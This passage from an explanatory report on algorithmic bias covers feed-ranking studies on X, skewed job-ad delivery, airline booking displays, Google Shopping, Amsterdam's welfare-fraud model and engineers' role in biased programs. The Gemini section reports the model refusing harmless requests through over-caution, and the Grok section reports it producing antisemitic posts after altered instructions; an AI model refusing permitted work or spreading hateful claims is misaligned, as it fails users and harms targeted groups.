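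The third feed had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Twitter's ranking had probably influenced whom they followed over the years, so it would have affected the chronological feed too.

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with people's broader values. They surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 values, such as tolerance and humility, then scored the posts in each person's feeds on the same values. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the person's values, but posts that X's ranking promoted tended to clash with them. The researchers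 write in Stuff that X was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe.

The researchers traced the mismatch to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things they didn't. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet seemed to have an outsized influence on what people saw next. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that this might be because X had more right-wing content or because Democrats argued more with posts they disliked. The study was observational, so it cannot show that replying caused the feed to change.

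X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, came close to confirming the explanation. Responding to the study, Bier wrote that X's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that staff knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. The month before, X had raised the weight of replies to friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (Bier called the change a "15x boost". In the published code it adds 15 to the usual 5, which makes the weight four times as large.)

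### Changing the feed to see what it does to opinions

These studies describe what people saw. Testing whether a feed changes anyone's mind takes an experiment, and two large experiments on X had different results on hostility between parties.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, rearranged people's X feeds without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and sent them to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts people normally saw met this standard.

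After three days of ordinary use, the extension rearranged some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts. Everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
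| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Piccardi and colleagues point out that hostility between American parties has taken about three years to grow by two degrees. The intervals only just exclude zero, though, so the true effects could be tiny. Oddly, adding a few hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. The change in anger did not last until the survey after the study, and nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day. The study also included only people who used X on a computer and saw a fair amount of politics there.

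The researchers suggest that a platform could make this change without losing much engagement, because they found no significant effect on the time people spent on X or on how often they liked and shared posts. But the sample was too small to rule out a drop in resharing that would matter to a company. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That rate is over a third lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

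In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking instead of a modified one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off.

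Turning it on moved people to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the ranked one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

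The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. People's party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change. Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

Data from the extension that some participants installed suggest why. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed was 20% more likely to show a conservative post, 3% more likely to show a liberal one, 27% more likely to show a post from a political activist, and 58% less likely to show one from a news organisation. People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists. They would still see those activists' posts if they later turned the ranking off, which could explain why turning it off had no effect. It could also explain why an earlier study on Facebook and Instagram, which tested only turning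 the ranking off, found no political effects.

However, the people who had been using the chronological feed had chosen it, and may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure. The main effects are based on about 1,200 of these people and seem to come from Republicans and independents. The results also come from only one platform in one summer.

The experiment also does not show why X's feed leaned to the right. The published formula contains no term for a post's politics. The feed could have leaned right because conservative posts got more replies that year, or because an owner boosted favoured accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

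The two experiments' results on hostility between parties conflict less than they seem to. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all of the most hostile posts from X's ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared the ranked feed with a chronological one, which also contains many hostile posts.

### Does engagement show what people want?

A platform could answer that people's behaviour is better evidence of what they want than what they tell researchers. People may say they want serious news because it sounds good, then spend the evening watching dog videos. Twitter's own tests showed that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 82% of people who switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Even in the survey by Milli and colleagues, users slightly preferred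 the ranked tweets overall. Behavioural data is also plentiful, whereas few users fill in surveys.

This defence has some force against the claim that people really want a chronological feed. It does less to justify any particular ranking, because "engagement" covers different behaviours. The user in the opening example is more likely to like post A and more likely to reply to post B. Someone has to decide how many likes a reply is worth before this behaviour can show which post the user prefers. X has put the figure at 54, 27 and 10 at different times, and users' preferences are unlikely to have changed that much.

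Some engagement is also a poor sign that people want more of the same. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) quotes Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the study of values on X, as saying that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry. This is label bias in one sense, because replies serve as a proxy for interest and overstate it for posts that anger people. The article also says that as the algorithm gets better at reading people's behaviour, it drifts further from what they care about. The study looked at a single point in time and did not test this. But the reasoning is plausible as long as angry replies count in a post's favour, because more data would then make the system better at finding posts that provoke such replies.

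When people can choose how their feed is ranked, they choose an order quite different from the one based on engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), X users set the values they wanted their feed to express. The resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feed, which gave more room to individualistic values. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also clearly distinguished what draws them in from what an ideal feed should put first. They weighed qualities such as trustworthiness and relevance across the whole feed, which they can't do with a button on a single post.

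Even if designers ask users what they want, somebody still has to decide how far to follow those wishes and how much weight to give to the effects on everyone else. Milli and colleagues' third feed shows that users may ask for a feed in which the other side hardly appears. Epstein, who helped build a tool that reranks feeds by their users' values, told 404 Media that a feed containing only agreeable values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

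### Job adverts that nobody aimed at men

The argument that engagement with an item reveals what people want also depends on their having seen it. Advertising systems rank items too. When a person opens a page, the platform runs an automated auction for the advertising space, taking into account both what advertisers will pay and how likely the person is to respond.

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a Facebook advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They set it to reach men and women alike, but more men than women saw it. Women who saw the advert were, if anything, more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest does not explain the gap. The gap arose because many advertisers bid to reach young women, which makes it more expensive to show them any advert. A system that gets the most for an advertiser's money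 will therefore show the advert to men.

Suppose, for example, that showing the advert a thousand times costs $5 for men and $8 for women, and that 1.0% of men and 1.2% of women click. A click then costs $0.50 from a man and about $0.67 from a woman, so a $1,000 budget buys 2,000 clicks from men or 1,500 from women. A system told to get as many clicks as possible will show the advert to men, even though women are more likely to click. More data would only make its estimates of these costs more precise.

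The value choice was to maximise clicks per dollar without any condition on who sees the advert. Nobody involved wants to keep women out of engineering. The advertiser asked for both sexes, and the cosmetics company that bids for young women's attention has no view about science careers. An advertiser could try to correct the result with a separate campaign for women, but rules against targeting job adverts by sex can prevent that.

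Content as well as prices can skew who sees an advert. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content. Adverts for timber jobs went mostly to white men, and adverts for supermarket cashiers went mostly to women. The researchers also made some pictures almost transparent, so that software could detect them but people could not see them. Facebook delivered these adverts to much the same people as the visible versions, which suggests that an automated system was analysing the pictures and predicting who would respond.

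In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether Facebook was only matching people to jobs they were likely to want or be qualified for. They paired adverts for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed in their share of women. For example, they paired a pizza chain, whose drivers were mostly men, with a grocery delivery service, whose drivers were more often women. Facebook showed more women the advert from the company that already employed more women, though the qualifications were the same. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so selling job adverts online doesn't inevitably produce it.

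In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, discriminated by sex in its delivery of job adverts. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year. Neither body can force Meta to change. In the United States, Meta settled a government lawsuit over housing adverts in 2022 by agreeing to adjust delivery so that the people who see such an advert more closely resemble the people eligible to see it. It later extended the adjustment to job and credit adverts there. The adjustment can mean passing over the cheapest clicks to reach people the auction would have left out.

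## Choices made on purpose to favour an outcome

American Airlines and United Airlines wanted to sell their own seats when they supplied travel agents with booking software, whereas nobody at Facebook set out to show engineering adverts mainly to men. Agents used the software to compare flights on many airlines, and until 1984 it could list its owner's flights first. *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that this led agents to book more passengers on those flights. Rivals' flights were still listed, but an agent with a customer waiting has little reason to look past the first suitable flight.

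American Airlines' president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display of its flights was the competitive reason for creating its booking system. The next year, new government rules required such systems to display all participating airlines' flights fairly. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that American's system had 44,300 terminals in 10,600 travel agents' offices and United's had 32,660 in 7,400, so even a slight bias in the display could have shifted many bookings. Regulators let most of the rules lapse in January 2004 but kept the ban on biased displays for another six months, according to the Federal Register.

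A fair display still needs some order. Sorting by price helps cheap airlines, and sorting by journey time helps those with direct flights. These are value choices too, but a rival can respond to them by cutting fares or adding routes, whereas it can't respond to a rule that puts American Airlines first.

### Google's shopping results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in its search results. According to SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024), the Commission found that Google did this in 13 European countries by giving its own results a primary position. Rival services appeared as ordinary links, which Google's ranking adjustments could push further down.

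The two practices reinforced each other. Suppose a rival's page would normally come second, and a box of Google's own results at the top moves it to third. A rule that demotes comparison sites might then move it to thirtieth, where few people will see it. That rule doesn't apply to Google's box. ADVANT Beiten's *The implications of the GoogleShopping judgement* stresses this combination of self-promotion and systematic demotion.

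Google appealed and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced the final judgment on 10 September 2024 in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). According to Mondaq, the judges found Google's conduct in this case discriminatory, but did not hold that favouring one's own service is always unlawful. A search engine might have an honest reason to demote comparison sites, since many offer little except links to shops, but that reason would also apply to Google's own comparison service.

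### Boosting the owner's posts

In February 2023, a post about the Super Bowl by Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, got fewer views than President Biden's. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk's cousin James messaged engineers at 2:36 on Monday morning to ask for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform".

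Platformer reported that by that afternoon Twitter had exempted Musk's posts from the filters that choose what users see and boosted them by a factor of 1,000. If the factor multiplied the ranking score, a post that would normally score 0.10 would score 100, and the weights for likes and replies would hardly matter. TechSpot adds that, by one internal estimate, more than 90% of Musk's followers then saw the posts.

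Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, according to Fortune (2023). But while users were complaining that his posts filled their feeds, he had asked them in a post to "stay tuned while we make adjustments to the uh .… 'algorithm'" (Daily Maverick, *Musk forced algorithm change to help boost his tweets, platformer says*, 2023).

The message to engineers shows that Twitter treated the problem as urgent, though its wording would also fit an ordinary bug. The evidence for the exemption and the factor of 1,000 comes from Platformer's sources. Outsiders can check only the resulting change in reach. Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, describes figures that a researcher at Queensland University of Technology collected through Twitter's own data service. The figures appear to support the report, but a bug or a burst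 of public curiosity could also cause a sudden rise in reach.

### The instructions given to Grok

A chatbot's builders can change its behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the written instructions it receives before a user's question. xAI had trouble with Grok's system prompt three times in 2025.

| Month | What the instructions did | What xAI said or did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Told Grok not to give results that linked Musk or Donald Trump to misinformation | Said that an employee had added the line without approval |
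| May | Directed a specific answer on a political topic, after which Grok made claims of "white genocide" in South Africa | Said that someone had bypassed its review process, and began publishing the instructions |
| July | Told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated | Reversed changes to the instructions after racist replies |

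Igor Babuschkin of xAI gave the February explanation, as Tech Edition (2025) reported, and the company gave the May one in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The Decoder (2025) followed the changes through to July, when, according to PolitiFact, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

The instructions are good evidence of what somebody wanted Grok to do, but weaker evidence of who wanted it. Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the July change. The wording also does not prove that one sentence caused the antisemitic posts, since it called for well-substantiated claims and praise of Hitler is not well substantiated. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. The timing fits that explanation, but Grok had also learned partly from posts on X, and The Decoder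 points out that xAI disclosed little about the training. The cleanest test would be to put the same questions to the same model with and without the sentence.

### Telling purpose from accident

A system's outputs can show that it favours someone, but seldom why. Travel agents could see American's flights at the top of the screen, but only Crandall's testimony ruled out the possibility that the programmers had merely sorted the airlines by name.

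Strong evidence that a designer meant to favour an outcome includes an admission against the speaker's own interest, a document that states the aim before the result appears, or a line of code containing the beneficiary's name. A formula that rewards replies might help Musk by accident, but a rule that multiplies the scores of one account has few innocent explanations. A company's response after it learns of a skew is also evidence, although keeping a harmful rule may show only that the company did not care about the harm.

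Even when a choice is deliberate, it can be unclear whose intention it was. If xAI's account of the February incident is right, an employee acted deliberately without the company intending it. Outsiders can't verify much of that account, and a company has an obvious interest in blaming one person. xAI's review process is easier to judge, because the company promised to tighten its checks only after the second incident in three months.

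Proof that a choice was deliberate is also little help in working out its consequences. People usually make a choice with certain cases in mind, but the software applies it to every case.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google ran into this problem in February 2024, three weeks after its chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people. When users asked for historical figures, Gemini produced images such as Native Americans dressed as Vikings and Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people in Nazi uniform, according to GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race*. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

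Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that staff had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The aim makes sense for a request such as "a person walking a dog", where the image could show almost anyone. A user who gets only white dog-walkers might reasonably complain. A request for a German soldier in 1943 is different because history limits who should appear.

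Google's post establishes that the tuning was deliberate but the false pictures were unintended. It is less clear how the tuning worked. Gemini reworded each request and passed it to a separate image generator, Imagen 2. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* suggests that the problem arose in the rewording, where an instruction to add diversity probably applied to every picture of a person. Google had not confirmed that such an instruction existed. If it existed, training Imagen 2 on more pictures would not have helped, because the generator would still have received requests for the wrong people.

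### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials took far more care with Smart Check, a model the city developed from 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. They had good reason to be careful, because an earlier national algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam gave the journalists several versions of its welfare fraud model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out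 the method and figures.

An investigator could demand an applicant's bank statements or visit their home unannounced, and payments might be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications scoring above 0.56. Its builders left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a caseworker would judge an application "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

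#### Which mistakes to share equally

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, its term for the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so no group should bear more than its share of them. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) similarly advises builders to compare false positives when a system's intervention is punitive, and false negatives when it is assistive.

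Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of the whole group) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, and 70% more likely by the false positive rate. On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group counted as worth investigating.

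The city's measure is also less strict than it looks. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of each group would meet the city's goal. But a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as needing no investigation, so 37% of those applicants would be wrongly flagged, compared with 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed none. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as needing investigation, the real gap would be wider.

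A quite different measure could also be justified. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, describes the checks partly as a way to protect people from accepting money they would later have to repay. If the checks are assistive in this way, the relevant comparison is the share of cases the model missed. By the same figures, this was about 56% among Dutch applicants and 41% among non-Dutch applicants, which would mean the original model served Dutch applicants worse.

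#### Changing the weights of the training cases

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers' mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

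To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases by nationality. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula, whose effects match the changes the city made:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

Suppose there are 500 Western cases, of which 200 are investigation-worthy, and 500 non-Western cases, of which 300 are. Half of all cases have the label, so if nationality and label were unrelated, a quarter of all cases would be both Western and investigation-worthy. Only a fifth are, so each of these cases gets a weight of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. Each investigation-worthy non-Western case gets 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83. Among the cases that needed no investigation, each Western case gets about 0.83 and each non-Western case gets 1.25. After weighting, half of each group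 is investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to associate the label with features that reveal nationality.

On the test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap between these groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not examined.

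Such side effects are easy to overlook. Ionescu and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations in which a small group had a higher base rate of an illness than the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more sick people in the small group. Its false negative rate rose by six percentage points, or roughly 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed. A missed fraud check harms the person concerned less than a missed illness does, and the simulations assumed accurate labels, which Amsterdam did not have. Still, they show why a smaller gap does not mean that anyone is better off.

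#### The pilot

The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age, then called in March 2022 for the whole experiment to stop. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. On a web page on Open Research Amsterdam, the city credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention its call to stop the experiment.

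In 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the city's register.) The table shows which applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, as measured by the false positive share.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
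| Original model, tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, tests | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the number of flags to the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low for ordinary applicants and would have been simple to raise. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

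The reversal of the group gaps is harder to explain. With so few applications, some of it may be chance. The pilot also covered all incoming applications, while the training cases were people already chosen for investigation, so a correction calculated for the training cases may not have suited the pilot. Training on more past investigations would have made the weights more precise, but the people investigated would still not have been typical of all applicants.

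Some staff wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the Smart Check pilot. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the earlier claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

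Stopping the project sent the decisions back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this difficult because it replaced one biased process with another. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the problem lay deeper than the choice between the two processes. He asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it may be better to prevent fraud than to optimise its detection.

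### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Amsterdam's officials and their critics both wanted to avoid discrimination. In the United States, the government has treated some attempts to avoid it as a form of bias. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI. One of its examples is a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings.

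The order covers large language models that federal agencies buy. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, these models must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in the outputs. National security systems can be exempt. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

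On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget followed with detailed rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The office gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and told them to revise existing contracts where they could, Government Executive (2025) reported. The rules have been in force since that deadline and will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director extends them, according to Digital Policy Alert.

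Supporters can fairly say that a government should not pay for a system that misinforms its staff, and that taxpayers of all parties fund it. Critics see the rules as an attempt to impose one side's politics. The journalist Adi Robertson, in *The White House orders tech companies to make AI bigoted again*, describes the aim as control over the politics of chatbots. The order invites that suspicion by naming only one side's ideology as its leading example.

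Evidence can settle part of the dispute. Vikings were not Native Americans, so a model that draws them that way is wrong on any view of diversity. But suppose that 40% of a country's doctors are women, and a model asked for "a doctor" draws a woman only 10% of the time because women were 10% of the doctors in its training pictures. The vendor could leave the figure alone, raise it to 40% to match the profession, or raise it to 50% to treat the sexes alike. Under a rule about intentional judgements, a vendor that chooses 50% may have to defend the decision, while one that stays at 10% has no deliberate change to defend, even though 10% is the least accurate of the three figures.

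## Whether designers' unexamined attitudes reach the system

A vendor whose image model generates too few women doctors may never have made a decision about women. Its engineers may have looked at the model's images and seen nothing odd, because they also think of doctors as men. Or they may have had no such assumption, and the bias came entirely from the training images.

Two common explanations of algorithmic bias are biased programmers and biased data. If programmers' attitudes are the main cause, engineers with different attitudes will build differently biased systems from the same data, and a company can reduce bias by changing whom it hires or how it trains its engineers. If data are the main cause, similar engineers will build more biased systems from worse data, and the company would do better to spend its money on better data.

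### Four hundred engineers and a maths test

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested both explanations in a randomised experiment. They asked roughly 400 engineers to write programs that predict a person's maths score from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then applied the program to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions. These people had all taken a maths test as part of an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score.

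About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged almost four years.

The researchers randomly assigned engineers to four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received a "dataset of convenience", as the experiment's registered plan calls it (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If, for example, men and women do equally well but the sample leaves out the highest-scoring women, a program that learns from it will predict low scores for women even if its author has no opinion about women and maths.

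| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, but mainly because variance fell |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting a skewed sample | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

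The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. They planned two pass marks for students and two levels of extra credit for better predictions, while freelancers competed for prizes.

The test data included pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, so any difference between the two predictions had to come from the gender entry. Such pairs don't reveal whether a program marks women down indirectly, for instance by penalising part-time work, but comparing the predictions with the real scores can.

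Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased data caused most of the bias. But a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked more hours and responded more strongly to rewards. An extra hour of work probably achieves more when the data are good.

#### The engineers' own attitudes

The engineers also took an implicit association test on gender and careers. The test times people as they pair words, to measure associations they may not admit to. The researchers found no evidence that engineers who showed less implicit bias wrote less biased programs, or that women or engineers from minorities did.

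VentureBeat corrected its headline and article on the study because they misinterpreted the findings. The article's web address still describes white men as "the worst at reducing AI bias".

Gender did matter in another way. Two male engineers' programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions helped less than averaging a man's and a woman's. If two programs are equally accurate, their errors have variance σ² and the correlation between those errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

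σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging the two programs removes only 5% of the variance if their correlation is 0.9, and 25% if it is 0.5 (both correlations are invented). The larger reduction at the lower correlation is a good reason to want a mixed team, but averaging does little about bias that everyone's program shares. For example, if both programs underestimate women by five points, their average does too.

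The reminder had a similar limit, since it made predictions less scattered but did little to change the direction of their errors. The guide was meant to correct that direction. One standard correction gives more weight to the kinds of people the sample underrepresents, so if only one in four high-scoring women is in the data, each of them counts four times. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, though they may have been better programmers to begin with, and most engineers did not follow it.

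### What the engineers did not get to choose

The experiment is strong evidence about one stage, building a model after the target and data have been set. The researchers had already chosen a maths score as the target and randomly assigned who would get the skewed data. At the car-finance company CarCorp, choosing the target and the data was most of the project. An engineer's assumptions might matter most during those choices, when someone has to notice that a convenient dataset leaves people out, or ask whether maths scores are the right basis for hiring.

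In this experiment, "biased data" meant only that the sample was skewed in who entered it. Every label was a real test result, so the experiment does not show what engineers do with labels that reflect prejudice, such as managers' ratings.

The rewards may have mattered too. The researchers judged every program on a representative population, so an engineer who underestimated women lost marks or money. A company that tests its software on the same skewed records it trained on imposes no such penalty, so its engineers' careless assumptions could more easily go uncorrected.

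The finding about engineers from minorities is also weaker than it sounds. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or around 20 people spread over four groups, so a real difference between them and the others could easily have gone unnoticed. Most of the engineers were also students with little experience, although many such students go on to work at large internet companies.

### Bias that nobody wrote into the program

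The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, explains how a program can behave like a prejudiced person even though nobody put prejudice into it. Suppose an engineer wants a program to sort people into those who are good with computers and those who are bad with them. She gives it the ages of people she has already labelled. To classify someone new, the program finds the five people closest in age and takes a majority vote of their labels.

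If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will label a new 75-year-old as bad with computers. But the code contains no rule about old people; it only calculates distances between ages. Johnson calls this a "truly implicit" bias because the program behaves as if it followed a stereotype that is not written in its code.

People may work the same way. Johnson imagines two academics who each rush to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. One believes that old people are bad with computers. The other sincerely believes they are as good with computers as anyone, and can't say why she got up to help. She might have an unconscious belief about the elderly, or she might hold no such belief, even unconsciously, and be reacting to Jan's resemblance to people she has helped before.

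The age pattern in the data could have several causes. The engineer might have collected her data at a library on the day teenagers were teaching care-home residents to use social media. Whoever labelled the data might have been too quick to call older people incompetent. Or older people might really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because society gave them fewer chances to learn.

In that last case, a larger sample can make the treatment of individuals harsher. Suppose 60% of 75-year-olds are bad with computers. A majority vote among five randomly chosen 75-year-olds comes out "bad" about 68% of the time. With 101 voters, that rises to about 98%, so nearly every 75-year-old gets that label, including the 40% for whom it is wrong.

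Deleting age may not help, because the program can use something correlated with age. Johnson's example is trust in Fox News, an American channel whose typical viewer was about 65. Johnson argues that removing every such proxy would often discard real information too. Women write about 15% of the papers in philosophy journals but make up about 25% of philosophy staff, so a department that ignored publication records would stop disadvantaging them, but it would also lose a reasonable guide to who is good at research. Johnson concludes that bias has no purely algorithmic solution.

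The conclusion seems right, but making a selection fairer does not always make it less accurate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' hospital example showed that dropping predictors can improve both fairness and accuracy when the label is wrong. Johnson accepts that a measure such as academic success may have prejudice built into it, in which case "accuracy" means agreement with that prejudice.

Johnson's argument shows that a biased output is not enough to establish that the programmer's attitudes are to blame, but it does not rule this out. In the example, the engineer chose age as the feature because she thought it was relevant, and she might never examine an assumption like that.

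It can be hard to separate the influence of people from that of data. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that unfairly rejected women and people whose names did not sound European. The programmer had carefully studied how staff chose applicants, so the program reflected real people's attitudes, but not necessarily the programmer's own.

### Values a whole profession shares

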